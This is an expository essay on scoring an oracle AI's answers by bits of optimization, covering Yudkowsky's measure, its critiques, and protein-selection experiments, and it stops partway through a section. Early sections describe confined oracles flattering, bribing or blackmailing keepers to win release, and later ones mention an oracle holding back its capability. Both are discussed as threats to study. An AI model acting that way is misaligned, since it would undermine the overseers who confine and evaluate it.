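# Bits of optimization in an oracle's answer as a measure of how much design it contains

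## Oracles, design questions and the idea of counting bits

In the literature on AI safety, an oracle is an AI that can act on the world only by answering questions. People read its answers and decide for themselves what to do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested the name, according to *Oracle AI*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum that has hosted much of the argument about such systems. A commenter on *Oracle*, an entry on the AI alignment site Arbital, complained that the word means something else in complexity theory, where an oracle is an imaginary black box that instantly solves one fixed problem and doesn't converse in plain English.

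Oracles are attractive because an AI that only talks looks easier to make safe than one that acts. In *Thinking inside the box*, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2012) reviewed ways to control an oracle and cautiously concluded that it is probably safer than an unconfined AI. Armstrong gave one reason in a companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would each want to build their own values into an autonomous AI, and would quarrel over the result, but they could all agree that a safe oracle is one that stays confined and answers accurately.

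### What an answer can do

Accurate answers still change what people do. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) point out in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* that even a perfectly confined AI can affect the world through its answers. A skilled oracle that wanted more control could flatter, bribe or blackmail its keepers, or choose answers that make its release more likely. Armstrong cites some informal evidence that an AI could talk its way out. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky played a confined AI against human gatekeepers, who stood to win $10 if they kept him in, and he persuaded them to release him in three games of five. Five games with such small stakes prove little about a real system with trained guards, though an AI might also be more persuasive than a human. Armstrong also worries about brilliant technology with a hidden flaw, an economy so dependent on the oracle that nobody dares switch it off,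 and owners who put honest answers to destructive use.

Most of these dangers suppose an oracle with aims of its own, but the one in John Wentworth's *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario* (2020) does not. He imagines asking a future language model to design a cheap fusion generator that he can build in his garage. The design works, he shares the plans online, and soon the world has clean power. But the generator can easily be converted into a bomb. The model would have told him this if he had asked, but it never occurred to him to ask. Nobody can withdraw the plans once they are online, and the user of a system that reasons beyond human ability would have difficulty knowing what else to ask.

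One reader of the post objected that a knife isn't inherently safe either, and that the usual case for tool-like AI is only that it doesn't work against its user. Another saw the story as a problem of dangerous technology in too many hands, with no failure by the AI. Both are fair points about blame, but the plans are equally dangerous either way. The scenario is useful because the harm comes entirely from the text of the answer and requires no manipulation.

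### Facts, designs and rewording

Some answers contain no design. If someone asks an oracle whether tin or iron melts first, the correct answer, tin, gives them one fact. A request for an alloy that survives 1,200 degrees is a design question, because its answer is something to build, run or carry out, and the test of the answer is whether it works. A correct recipe lets the reader make a furnace part that they couldn't make before.

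Almost any design question can be rephrased as a factual one, so an oracle that answers only factual questions could still produce designs. For example, a list of every mixture of ten metals in whole percentages has about 4.3 trillion entries. The question of which mixture on the list holds its shape longest at 1,200 degrees has the same form as the one about tin and iron. It also has a true answer, which is an alloy recipe.

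In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky (2008) gave an extreme example of this with the question "What is the code of an AI that always does the right thing?" It has the same grammatical form as "What is the capital of France?", but any oracle able to answer it correctly must already have solved the whole problem of building a well-meaning AI, so asking an oracle saves no work. LessWrong's classification of oracles has the same difficulty. It separates an Advisor, which works out what people ought to do, from a Question-Answerer, which gathers data and computes an answer, but concedes that the two may be hard to tell apart.

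A much stricter rule could keep designs out. Arbital mentions an oracle that reports only whether a given theorem has a proof in the standard axioms of set theory. According to the entry, people might be able to build this oracle safely, but nobody can see how to use it to save the world. So a filter on wording is either easy to get around or so strict that it removes much of what people wanted an oracle for.

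Still, the question about tin and iron has two candidate answers, while the one about the list of alloys has 4.3 trillion.

### Counting how small the target is

The proposal is to measure how much design an answer contains by how small a target it hits, counted in bits, because an answer that hits a very small target must have taken a lot of searching to find. A harmless fact should score low and a powerful design high, however the question is worded.

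The reasoning behind this measure goes back to *Dreams of Friendliness*, where Yudkowsky was replying to people who thought an oracle would need no goals because it only answers questions. He argued that good answers are rare among all possible strings of text, so a system that reliably produces them has to steer towards them. The smaller the target it can hit within a large space of designs, the stronger the steering. A person who says "7:30" when asked the time relies on a watch, the money that bought it and a brain that knew where to look, even though answering doesn't feel like steering.

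The watch also shows a weakness in the inference. A twelve-hour dial has 720 minutes, so naming the right one by chance is fairly unlikely, but reading it off the watch takes only a glance. Picking the right answer from many possibilities is good evidence against luck. It is weaker evidence about how much searching anyone did, when they did it, or whether the product of that search is in the answer or remained in the watch.

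The count is measured in bits. One bit is the information that halves a set of equally likely possibilities, so two bits are enough to pick one out of 4, and k bits are enough to pick one out of 2^k. The base-2 logarithm of the number of possibilities, written log2, is the number of halvings needed to get down to one.

Suppose a lock has 1,000 possible combinations, from 000 to 999, and only one opens it. Each bit represents one halving of the possibilities, and narrowing 1,000 combinations to one takes log2(1,000), or about 9.97, halvings. An answer that opens the lock has therefore hit a target of about 10 bits. If the lock is worn and 10 combinations open it, one in a hundred works, and the count falls to log2(100), or about 6.6 bits. If 500 combinations open it, half of all guesses succeed and the count is 1 bit.

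The general rule, which Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) proposed, is to take the share of possibilities that do at least as well as the one chosen:

bits of optimization = −log2(share of possibilities that do at least as well)

The words "at least as well" matter when results can be better or worse by degrees. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives the example of someone who gets the second-best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight, or a quarter, are at least that good, which corresponds to 2 bits of optimization.

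The share of guesses that open the lock depends on how the guesses are picked. The lock figures assume a person who spins the dials blindly, so that every combination is equally likely. This assumed way of picking at random is the reference distribution, and the bit count can change a good deal with it. Suppose the lock opens at 123. That answer scores about 10 bits if the reference is blind spinning. Ordinary people like 123 and might try it one time in fifty, so the same answer scores only log2(50), about 5.6 bits, if the reference is their guesses.

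For a lock, most people would accept blind spinning as the default. Designs have no such obvious default, and a commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* called finding the right default distribution "the entire problem". Her example was a taco, which is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert, so the same taco represents very different amounts of optimization in the two places. For an alloy, the default could be someone who picks percentages at random, or a metallurgist who would never try most of the possible recipes. Good recipes are presumably a far larger share of what the metallurgist would try.

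### Three quantities on one lock

Talk of "the bits in an answer" runs together three quantities, and the lock is simple enough to pull them apart.

Answer length is the number of bits needed to write the answer down in an agreed code. Ten bits can label 1,024 things, so they are enough for any combination of the three-digit lock, whether one combination opens it or 500 do. A different code can give a different length. Typed as ordinary text, at eight bits a character, the same three digits take 24 bits.

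Bits of optimization measure how narrow a target the answer hits, as above.

Reader's gain measures how much the answer helps the person who receives it. It starts from the reader's baseline, the chance that the reader succeeds without the answer:

reader's gain = log2(chance of success with the answer ÷ reader's baseline)

Someone who knows nothing about the lock and has one try succeeds one time in 1,000. The right combination makes success certain, a gain of about 10 bits. Someone who already knows two of the three digits would have succeeded one time in ten, so the same answer gives them a gain of log2(10), or about 3.3 bits.

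| Lock and reader (one try) | Answer length | Bits of optimization | Reader's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 combination opens it; reader knows nothing | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 combinations open it; reader knows nothing | 10 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| 500 combinations open it; reader knows nothing | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 combination opens it; reader knows two digits | 10 | 10 | 3.3 |
| 1 combination opens it; reader knows all three | 10 | 10 | 0 |

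In the first three rows the last two columns agree, because an ignorant reader with one try is choosing at random, exactly as the reference distribution assumes. This is probably why people confuse the two quantities. When they judge a solution, they discount what they could have done themselves. *Measuring Optimization Power* touches on this when it notes that a solution obvious to a human counts for little in human eyes, even if a chimpanzee could never find it.

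The gain can also be larger than the bits of optimization. A reader who trusts an outdated note, and so has only one chance in 10,000 of dialling the right combination, gains 13.3 bits from the correct answer. The gain also depends on the number of tries. Someone with 100 tries has a baseline of one in ten. A burglar with an hour can try all 1,000 combinations, so the answer saves the hour but doesn't raise the chance of success. For a harder design question the answer might save decades, but a measure based on eventual success would not count that saving unless it included a deadline.

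Length and narrowness differ more with the alloys. Suppose that one mixture in a thousand survives 1,200 degrees. A recipe that works then has 10 bits of optimization, the same as the lock. Specifying which of the 4.3 trillion mixtures it is takes 42 bits, or 72 if the list gives proportions in tenths of a per cent, although the share of mixtures that survive hardly changes. Most of the extra digits specify details that don't affect whether the alloy survives. Asking for the best mixture on the original list, as the factual rewording did, also raises the bits of optimization to 42, even if the best mixture lasts only a minute longer than the second best.

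A very short answer can add many more bits of optimization than it contains. *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* (dr s, 2023) takes up Wentworth's question of how many bits of optimization a person can get from observing a single bit, and finds no upper limit. Suppose the reader knows the combination, but there are two identical doors, and trying the wrong one sets off an alarm and ends the attempt. The one-bit answer "left" raises the chance of success from a half to certainty, a gain of 1 bit. But choosing the right door and entering the right combination is one possibility in 2,000, or about 11 bits. Without the answer, the reader achieves those 11 bits half the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of 5.5. The one-bit answer therefore adds 5.5 bits of optimization, and with a thirty-digit combination it would add about 50.

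A count of bits needs to state whose choice it covers. As a choice between two doors, "left" hits a target of 1 bit. The 11 bits belong to the reader's whole action, and most of them came from the combination, which the reader already had. An oracle's answer to an expert may work in much the same way, adding a small piece to what someone who already knows nearly everything needed.

The baseline is the hardest of these numbers to get for the answers people worry about. Nobody knows the chance that a hobbyist would have designed Wentworth's fusion generator unaided. If it is one in a billion, the plans give the hobbyist about 30 bits, and if it is one in a trillion, they give about 40. Because the measure is logarithmic, an error of a factor of a thousand shifts the result by only about 10 bits, but a baseline of exactly zero gives no finite figure.

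Applying Yudkowsky's 2008 measure to an answer tests whether the bit count depends on the choice of reference distribution. Random libraries of molecules and repeated answers from a language model test whether sampling can estimate the share of possible answers that do at least as well. A one-line counterexample from 2026 to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, tests how much search it can take to find a short text. Passwords and seeds test whether a target can be narrow without containing any design. Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth oracle, which can only choose from a short list of permitted answers, tests whether a cap on length also limits what an answer can do. A series of yes-or-no answers tests whether a design can get past such a cap piece by piece, and a plan to cure cancer tests whether a narrower target makes an answer more dangerous.

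## Yudkowsky's 2008 measure applied to an answer

Yudkowsky sketched his measure in September 2008 in a post called *Optimization*, and set it out in detail six weeks later in *Measuring Optimization Power*. He was thinking of minds and evolution, processes that push the world towards some outcomes and away from others. An oracle's answer is text that somebody may or may not act on, so the measure needs some adapting before anyone can use it to score an answer.

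### The definition step by step

The calculation needs a preference ordering and a measure. The ordering ranks the outcomes from worst to best, with ties allowed, but does not include how much better one outcome is than another. The measure is the weight that the reference distribution gives to each outcome. In the simplest case, all the weights are equal.

Suppose a courier has to visit five addresses and return to the depot. There are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders in which to do it. The courier asks an oracle for a good one and gets a route of 14 kilometres. Scoring it takes four steps:

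1. Rank the 120 orders by length, with the shortest at the top.
2. Count the orders at least as good as the oracle's. Say that six of them, including the oracle's own, are 14 kilometres or shorter.
3. Divide by the total, which gives 6/120, or one in 20.
4. Take minus log2 of that share, which is about 4.3 bits.

The shortest route would score log2(60), or 5.9 bits, rather than log2(120), because a round trip is equally long in both directions and two orders therefore tie for first place. An order drawn at random scores about 1.4 bits on average, since some land near the top by luck, so very low scores mean little.

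Yudkowsky took logarithms because the shares quickly become tiny. Someone shuffling the letters of a book would need far more than a trillion tries to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's. Logarithms also let the scores of unrelated problems be added. If a second van has its own five addresses, and the oracle's route for it is also one in 20, the pair of routes is one in 400, or 8.6 bits.

### Plans, devices and obvious solutions

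The length of a route is certain, but most answers to design questions are plans whose results depend partly on luck. Suppose the courier cares about time, and the oracle's route crosses a drawbridge that is down nine days in ten. The trip takes 40 minutes when the bridge is down and 100 minutes when it is up. If the scorer looks only at the day's result, the same answer gets a high score on most days and a terrible one on the rest.

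In the sixth note on his definition, Yudkowsky deals with this by scoring the plan. The scorer calculates each plan's expected utility, the probability-weighted average value of its results, and then finds the share of plans that do at least as well as the chosen one. The drawbridge route averages 46 minutes. If 12 of the 120 orders average 46 minutes or less, the plan is in the top tenth and scores 3.3 bits, whether the bridge is up or down that day.

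This takes more information than the original definition. A ranking can't be averaged, so the scorer needs numerical values for the results, as well as their probabilities. In *Optimization* Yudkowsky noted that a scorer who knows less than the planner will tend to score the planner too low. For example, an oracle might know that the bridge will stay down all week and choose a route that looks mediocre to the scorer but is one of the best. The main sign of this would be plans that keep turning out better than the scorer expected, so people may not learn how powerful an oracle's designs are until they have used them.

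His seventh note covers devices. People attach little value to a Toyota Corolla for its own sake, but they can rank it by how useful it is for getting around. The car contains roughly 10^29 atoms, and only a tiny fraction of the ways to arrange them would produce a vehicle. Rearranging just the parts of the air conditioner would nearly always stop it from working.

A device can be easier to score than a final outcome, because the scorer doesn't have to know what the device is for. Yudkowsky imagined finding alien machinery with superconducting cables that work at high temperatures. Anyone could recognize the cables as an excellent way to move electricity without knowing what the aliens used it for. Similarly, a scorer can rate an alloy recipe on heat resistance alone, but the recipe then gets the same score whether the alloy goes into a furnace or a missile.

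In the eighth note, Yudkowsky attributed the discount people give to obvious solutions to a change of reference distribution. The judge compares the solution with what a mind of ordinary ability would come up with instead of random noise. Suppose a courier who always drives to the nearest unvisited address travels 14 kilometres or less on half of all days. Judged against that habit, the oracle's 14-kilometre route is worth 1 bit. This is close to the reader's gain only if the judge and the reader have similar abilities. An expert in logistics might give no credit for a route that a new courier would never have found.

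Human judges also tend to credit a method only once. Yudkowsky's example was Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Its programmers did their optimization once, while the machine had to find good moves again in every game. An oracle that plans routes for a hundred vans would score about 430 bits, at 4.3 bits per route, even if one short program found them all. If the oracle handed over the program itself, the scorer would have to rank it among programs rather than routes.

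### What the scorer has to choose

By this point the scorer has made several decisions, each of which can change the result a lot. The table shows five ways to score one answer, the courier's shortest route written as five letters. The calculations use the assumptions that half of all orderings would get the courier home on time and that the courier finds a shortest route unaided one time in four.

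| What the scorer counts | Share at least as good | Score in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Orders of the five addresses, ranked by length | 2 in 120 | 5.9 |
| Strings of five letters from A to E, repeats allowed | 2 in 3,125 | 10.6 |
| Strings of any five letters of the alphabet | 2 in 11,881,376 | 22.5 |
| Orders, ranked only by whether the courier is on time | 60 in 120 | 1 |
| Routes the courier would have driven without the oracle | 1 in 4 | 2 |

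The first three rows use different spaces of possibilities, and any string that isn't a route ranks below every route. The fourth row uses a coarser ordering. The last row changes the reference distribution, and this choice matters enough that the Jacobian counterexample gets its own worked comparison.

The last row also scores the answer by its effect on what the courier does, while the others score the text. The two approaches agree if the comparison is with random texts given to the same courier, who drives whatever they say, because the share of texts at least as good is then also the share of results at least as good. If one random text in 1,024 would be exactly the oracle's text, then at least one in 1,024 would have the same effect, so the effect can't score more than 10 bits. This limit disappears when the comparison is with a person who gets no text, since that person might have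 done something much worse than follow a random suggestion.

Scoring an answer's effects also makes the space of outcomes hard to define. If the outcomes are complete states of the world, each one includes the presence or absence of the oracle, so no world with an oracle exactly matches a world without one. The scorer has to ignore some details to compare the two, and the definition doesn't specify which.

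The ordering can also leave out important effects. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin not come up heads on its next flip. It vaporizes the coin, then surrounds a star with machinery so that it can keep checking that the coin is gone. Its score is still about 1 bit, because half of all flips would have met that goal anyway.

Stuart Armstrong suggested a way round this in *How to measure optimisation power* (2012). Researchers had been looking for measures of whether an AI's actions leave the world nearly unchanged, and he proposed using them in reverse, to detect large departures from the status quo. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) defines an oracle's power along these lines. It compares the states and actions that would follow if a person kept to their default behaviour with those the oracle can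 bring about. The distance between the two is their total variation, the largest difference in the probability of any event.

This definition needs no preference ordering, so machinery around a star would register. But it treats a cure and a catastrophe alike if they are equally far from the default. It also barely distinguishes between large effects. For one try at a lock, an answer that raises the chance of success from one in a thousand to certainty moves the probability by 0.999. If the starting chance is one in a million, the probability moves by 0.999999, which is barely more, while the score in bits doubles from about 10 to about 20.

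### Bigger spaces and longer searches

Several early critics complained that the score mostly reflects the number of possible answers. For example, a machine might have to print a non-negative whole number, where smaller is better, and print 0. If it has room for ten digits, 0 is the best of 10^10 possible answers and scores 33 bits. If it has room for twenty digits, 0 scores 66 bits, although it was no harder to find.

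One reply is to weight the numbers unequally. Suppose the reference distribution gives half its weight to one-digit numbers, a quarter to two-digit numbers and so on. Zero then has one chance in 20 and scores 4.3 bits, however wide the printer is. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* suggested a general version, in which outcomes that a short computer program can produce get more weight. This makes the score stable, but people can still disagree about which weights to use.

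Comparing the scores of two answers to the same question is safer than relying on a single score. Adding useless strings to the courier's list raises the shortest route's score from 5.9 to 10.6 bits, but it also adds 4.7 bits to the 14-kilometre route, so the gap between them stays at 1.6 bits. A rule that blocks every answer above 30 bits would mean nothing until somebody fixed the space of possible answers.

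The complaint about effort is harder to answer. Toby, another commenter, compared two tasks whose output is 10 million bits long. In the first, neighbouring bits must be the same. Only two strings qualify, all zeros and all ones, so a correct answer scores 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the bits must form an MP3 file of a pleasant song. The second task scores lower because far more strings qualify, but it takes something like a composer, while a few lines of code can solve the first.

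Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy because Toby sees the pattern at once. A mind that could only try random strings and learn whether each one passed would find it harder than the song. He thinks the human sense of what is impressive is complicated and should be built up from a simpler notion such as this one. This is a reasonable defence of the definition, but it doesn't help someone who wants to screen an oracle's answers, because ten million zeros get almost the highest possible score and contain no design worth worrying about.

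The comments on *How to measure optimisation power* give a cleaner pair of examples. One puzzle is to find the 100-bit number that makes a sum correct, and the other is to find the only setting of 100 on-off switches that makes a long logical formula true. A random guess has a one in 2^100 chance of solving either, so both answers score 100 bits. Subtraction solves the first immediately. Nobody knows a method that quickly solves every puzzle of the second kind, and an AI that had one would be far more capable than a calculator.

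Armstrong argued in the same discussion that the measure already includes effort indirectly. An AI that searches every possibility one by one, and will be destroyed in a year if it has produced nothing, will probably achieve nothing and score zero. His critic replied that the same search would then score differently after ten minutes than after ten years. Armstrong accepted this because he took the score to belong to a whole system, including its hardware and power supply. He saw a problem only for people who want to score an algorithm in the abstract. His reply works for agents with a time limit, but the text of a finished answer scores the same whether it took a second or a century to produce.

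In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky suggested dividing optimization power by the resources used and calling the result intelligence. Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025) include effort more directly in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, where they measure biological intelligence by search efficiency. They define this as the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of the effort a random walk requires to the effort the organism's own search requires.

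A lock has 1,000 combinations, and the random walk is blind guessing with repeats, which takes 1,000 tries on average. Working through the combinations in order takes about 500, for an efficiency of 0.3. A safe-cracker who needs only ten tries has an efficiency of 2. All three methods find the same three digits, and so hit the same 10-bit target.

METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, likewise treats performance and expenditure as separate variables. Models can be compared by the scores they reach for a given expenditure, or by the least expenditure each needs to reach a given score, which is finite only if the model can reach that score at all. This kind of efficiency is useful to know about an oracle, since a search that uses few resources can be repeated on many questions. But it is a property of the oracle, and the reader of an answer usually can't see it.

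### Luck as evidence

Yudkowsky also meant a high score as evidence that something was steering towards the result. A commenter objected that this repeats a familiar mistake with p-values, which measure how often chance alone would give a result at least as extreme as the one observed. The strength of the evidence depends on how probable the actual result is under each explanation, but the score uses the probability of any result at least as good, which includes better results that didn't happen.

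In the commenter's example, everyone knows that any optimizer in the area would reach at least 100 bits, and a result of 10 bits turns up. Chance produces something that good only once in 1,024 tries, but an optimizer would have done better, so the result is evidence that none was involved. The commenter allowed that the problem goes away if an optimizer is equally likely to reach any number of bits. In that case each extra bit roughly doubles the odds in favour of an optimizer.

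The objection matters for an oracle because a modest answer from a very capable one could mean either that the question had no better answer or that the oracle held something back, and the score alone can't distinguish these. The score is still valid as a description of the answer, since six of the courier's 120 orders are 14 kilometres or shorter regardless of who found the route or how.

A related objection in the discussion under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* was that someone who knows exactly how a program works won't be surprised by its output, so nothing would count as an optimizer to a person who knew everything. The reply was that the score is meant to measure how surprising the result would be to someone who believed no optimizer was present.

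That belief can be hard to construct. A visitor whose friend drives them to the airport through unfamiliar streets can't predict a single turn but is confident of arriving. To score the friend's driving, the visitor has to compare it with that of a driver who turns at random, even though nobody expected the friend to drive that way. An oracle's answer could be compared with random letters, a blank page or a competent human's answer.

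### How much better

Armstrong's main objection in 2012 was that the score measures how hard a solution is to find but not how good it is. An AI whose solution was ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one, but only slightly better, would be nothing to fear. Some replies treated this as a virtue of the measure. If half of all solutions already achieve 99 per cent of what is possible, another hundred bits can add at most one per cent, because the problem leaves little room for improvement. That is true, but it concedes Armstrong's point, since someone who sees only the number of bits can't tell whether there is no room left for improvement or whether a few more bits would make the solution much better.

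Without the missing information, an ordering also isn't enough to compare gambles in general, as Mateusz Bagiński pointed out in *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024). For example, it doesn't determine whether an even chance of the best or third-best outcome is better than a certain second-best. Treating the bits as values and averaging them would allow the comparison, but he observed that this turns the problem back into maximizing a numerical reward, which the ordering was supposed to avoid.

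Averaging bits can also give a higher score to a plan with a lower expected value. Suppose a prototype can fail, work or work very well, with values of 0, 3 and 4, and each result has a one-in-three chance by default. Failing scores 0 bits, working scores log2(3/2), or 0.58, and working very well scores log2(3), or 1.58. A recipe that always works scores 0.58 bits and has an expected value of 3. A recipe that fails half the time and works very well the other half averages 0.79 bits, but its expected value is only 2.

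*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tried to fix this by replacing probability with value in Yudkowsky's measure. The new score depends on the share of the default's expected value, measured from the worst outcome, that comes from results at least as good as the one achieved. For the best prototype, the share is 4/7, which gives a score of 0.81 bits. But adding an explosion worth −1,000 to the list of outcomes raises the score to 1.58 bits, even though the explosion has no chance of happening.

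As the explosion gets worse, the score approaches the one given by the 2008 formula, which ignores the sizes of the differences. The post is therefore wrong that a bad enough addition can make the score as low as anyone likes. But an impossible event still changes the score, which is reason enough to reject the repair.

The post also examined a proposal by Wentworth, who showed how to turn values into code lengths so that maximizing expected value is the same as minimizing average description length. Each extra unit of value then counts as one bit. But units of value are arbitrary, so a courier who values short routes and measures them in metres would get a thousand times as many bits as one who drives the same streets but measures in kilometres.

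A proof from August 2023 explains why repairs like these keep failing. It concerns scores that compare the probabilities of outcomes under some action with their probabilities by default, given a numerical value for each outcome. It starts from six properties that one might want such a score to have:

1. Continuity: a tiny change in the probabilities or values never makes the score jump.
2. Invariance under scaling: multiplying every value by the same positive number changes nothing.
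3. Invariance under translation: adding the same amount to every value changes nothing.
4. Zero for no change: an action that leaves expected value where it was scores zero.
5. Strict monotonicity: an action with higher expected value always gets a higher score.
6. Convex-linearity: choosing between two actions at random earns the average of their scores, weighted by the chance of each.

A score can meet all six requirements only if it is expected value itself, in some choice of units and with the default set to zero. One example is the gain in expected value divided by the gap between the best and worst outcomes. The impossibility comes from a seventh, informal requirement that the measure be interesting and not weird, meaning that it should give some insight that expected value doesn't. A score that meets the first six seems unable to do this, but that is a judgement rather than a theorem,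 since nobody has formally defined "interesting".

The proof starts from convex-linearity, which requires an action's score to be an average of numbers attached to the separate outcomes. Strict monotonicity requires those numbers to rank every gamble exactly as the values do. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that two numerical scales that rank all gambles alike can differ only in their unit and zero point, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do. The fourth property then fixes the zero.

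Yudkowsky's measure satisfies the two invariances and convex-linearity but fails the other three properties. The prototypes show each failure. If the value of "works" rises gradually from 3 to 4, the score for "works very well" drops from 1.58 to 0.58 bits at the moment the two tie, which violates continuity. The default, which has equal chances, averages 0.72 bits although nothing has changed. The unreliable recipe scores higher than the reliable one, which violates strict monotonicity.

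Scott Garrabrant proposed giving up convex-linearity to keep the other five properties. His score is the smallest change to the default probabilities that would raise expected value at least as high as the action does. An action that changes the world drastically for a small benefit therefore scores no higher than the smallest change that gives the same benefit. When the action lowers expected value, a matching rule gives a negative score.

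It isn't obvious, however, that a measure of optimization should follow expected value. Suppose someone only wants money and can either take a menial job or rob a stranger at gunpoint and get away with it. If the job pays more, it scores higher under strict monotonicity, although the robbery is surely harder to carry out. One defence is that only useful optimization should count, which suits someone choosing between plans. Someone checking an oracle's answers for powerful designs may care more about what was hard to achieve, and would then have less reason to insist on the fourth and fifth properties.

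Some theorists now don't count bits. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) represents optimizing power by a number k. At k = 0 the initial probability distribution over states of the world is unchanged, and as k grows, probability concentrates on the states the agent values most. The paper doesn't specify how, because probability can be concentrated in more than one way.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) uses a similar dial, called optimization pressure, for an agent that pursues an imperfect stand-in for what people want. At low pressure, the agent's choices stay close to a uniform distribution over its possible policies (rules for what to do in each situation). The paper proves that for a suitable stand-in, a sufficiently constrained agent leaves people better off than they are today. At full optimization pressure, the agent causes a catastrophe unless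 the description of its goal is astronomically long. These dials are useful for proving what happens as optimizers get stronger, but they describe distributions of outcomes or policies, so nobody can calculate k from a single answer.

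## Counting by sampling: molecules from random libraries and repeated answers from a model

The courier had only 120 routes to rank, but nobody can list every possible alloy, protein or computer program. The score depends only on the share of possibilities that do at least as well as the answer, and a random sample can estimate that share. If someone tests a million random draws from the reference distribution and 1,000 work, the share is about one in 1,000 and a working answer scores about 10 bits. Biochemists were already taking samples like this in test tubes when Yudkowsky published his measure.

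### Functional information

The biochemist Jack Szostak had already introduced Yudkowsky's formula in 2003 under the name functional information, and *Functional Information and the Emergence of Biocomplexity* (2007) sets it out in general form. The calculation starts with a function, such as binding a particular molecule, and a measure of how well each possible sequence performs it. The functional information of a sequence is then its score on the formula, with sequences ordered by how well they perform and, in the simplest case, a reference distribution that picks among all sequences uniformly at random.

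*On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems* allows the function to be as general as stability or as specific as the efficiency of one enzyme reaction. A molecule that scores highly for one function may score zero for most others.

The 2007 chapter illustrates the formula with a ten-letter message to a fire department reporting a fire at the corner of Main Street and Maple Street. FIREONMAIN would probably work, and so might a version with a spelling mistake. The chapter supposes that about 1,000 strings would bring a quick response to roughly the right place. There are 141 trillion ten-letter strings, so one in 141 billion works, which is 37 bits of optimization (the chapter gives 36). Writing the message down takes 47 bits. If a longer string begins FIREATMAINSTANDMAPLEST, the engines will come whatever follows, so another hundred random letters would lengthen the answer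 by 470 bits without adding any optimization.

The figure of 1,000 strings is a guess, because nobody has tested the strings on fire departments. Letter strings are easy to list but hard to grade. For RNA, grading is easier, because a laboratory can measure how well any one molecule works, but it can't measure them all.

Small computer programs are easy to generate and grade. The same chapter describes an experiment with Avida, a simulated world of self-copying programs written in 26 kinds of instruction. A typical run generated 10 million random programs, each between 100 and 500 instructions long. About one in 1,000 could perform at least one logical or arithmetic operation. A working program therefore scores about 10 bits, although writing down a program of 300 instructions takes about 1,400 bits.

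The experimenters also ranked programs by how many times they performed one logical operation. The score rose fairly smoothly with the number of repetitions, except for jumps between 48 and 49 and between 58 and 59 that appeared in every run of the experiment. They suggest that several unrelated families of programs can perform the operation, each with its own maximum number of repetitions. Above that maximum, no program in the family would qualify, so the share of programs that do at least as well would fall suddenly.

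Above 73 repetitions they found only isolated champions, at different places in each run. Sampling reveals little about how rare these are, because the best of 10 million draws always looks like one in 10 million, or 23 bits, even if only one program in a trillion is that good.

### Random proteins that bind ATP

Measurement was badly needed because estimates varied so widely. In the 1980s, estimates of the chance that a random RNA molecule would do anything useful ranged from one in 10^5 (17 bits) to one in 10^50 (166 bits), according to *In Vitro Selection of Functional Oligonucleotides and the Origins of Biochemical Activity* (Carothers and Szostak, 2006).

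In 2001 Anthony Keefe and Szostak measured the corresponding share for proteins, which are chains of amino acids. They tested how often a random protein binds ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy. They made 6 trillion proteins, each with 80 randomly chosen amino acids (Mukhopadhyay, 2013, *Close to a miracle*). Each protein stayed attached to the strand of RNA that encoded it. Keefe and Szostak passed the mixture through a column with ATP fixed inside, washed away whatever didn't stick, and copied the RNA of the proteins that did to make the next batch. After eight rounds, 6.2 per cent of the batch bound to the column, according to Brem's *Searching sequence space for ATP-binding proteins* (2001).

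The 6.2 per cent is the share of working proteins in a batch that eight rounds of selection had enriched, so a working protein scores only 4 bits relative to that batch. Keefe and Szostak estimated that about one protein in 10^11 in the original random library binds ATP, which corresponds to 37 bits.

The survivors belonged to four unrelated families. Four out of 6 trillion would be one in 1.5 trillion, or about 40 bits. The published estimate of the share is about fifteen times higher, presumably because this kind of selection loses many working molecules, so the survivors give only a minimum count of those in the library. Because the score is logarithmic, the higher estimate lowers it by only about 4 bits.

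The answer length is much greater. There are 20 kinds of amino acid, so writing down a chain of 80 takes 80 × log2(20), or about 346, bits. If one sequence in 10^11 works, there are about 10^93 working sequences, and most of the 346 bits only distinguish this sequence from the other working ones.

Brem points out that the proteins the column selected in the first eight rounds seem to have used their attached RNA to help hold the ATP. Proteins that can hold ATP without the RNA may be rarer than one in 10^11, and would then score more than 37 bits.

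The column also tested only for binding. Further rounds of mutation and selection produced a much stronger binder, called 18-19, but it needed plenty of free ATP to stay folded. Smith, Rosenow and colleagues (2007) report in *Structural Insights into the Evolution of a Non-Biological Protein* that without ATP it clumped and fell out of solution within three days. They made mutated copies of it and repeated the selection in the presence of a chemical that unfolds proteins. Two amino acid changes dominated among the selected proteins. A protein with both changes stayed in solution without ATP, and the temperature at which half of it unfolded rose from 57.5 to 79.5 degrees.

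A useful protein has to bind its target and also survive storage. The share of random proteins that do both must be smaller than the share that bind, so the score for doing both must be higher, but the 2001 experiment couldn't measure it. Scoring an oracle's answer would have the same problem if the test covered only part of what people wanted.

### The cost of tighter binding

Armstrong objected that Yudkowsky's measure doesn't show how much better a high-scoring answer is. Chemists have measured this separately for one laboratory task. Carothers, Oestreich and colleagues (2004), in *Informational Complexity and Functional Activity of RNA Structures*, compared eleven RNA molecules that bind GTP, a close relative of ATP. The weakest needed 8 micromolar GTP for half of its copies to hold a GTP molecule, while the strongest needed 9 nanomolar, nearly 900 times less.

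For each of the eleven, they made mutated copies, selected the ones that still worked, and looked at what had changed. RNA is built from four nucleotides, so each position in the chain can hold up to 2 bits. A position counts for 2 bits if only one nucleotide works there, 1 bit if either of two works, and none if any of the four works.

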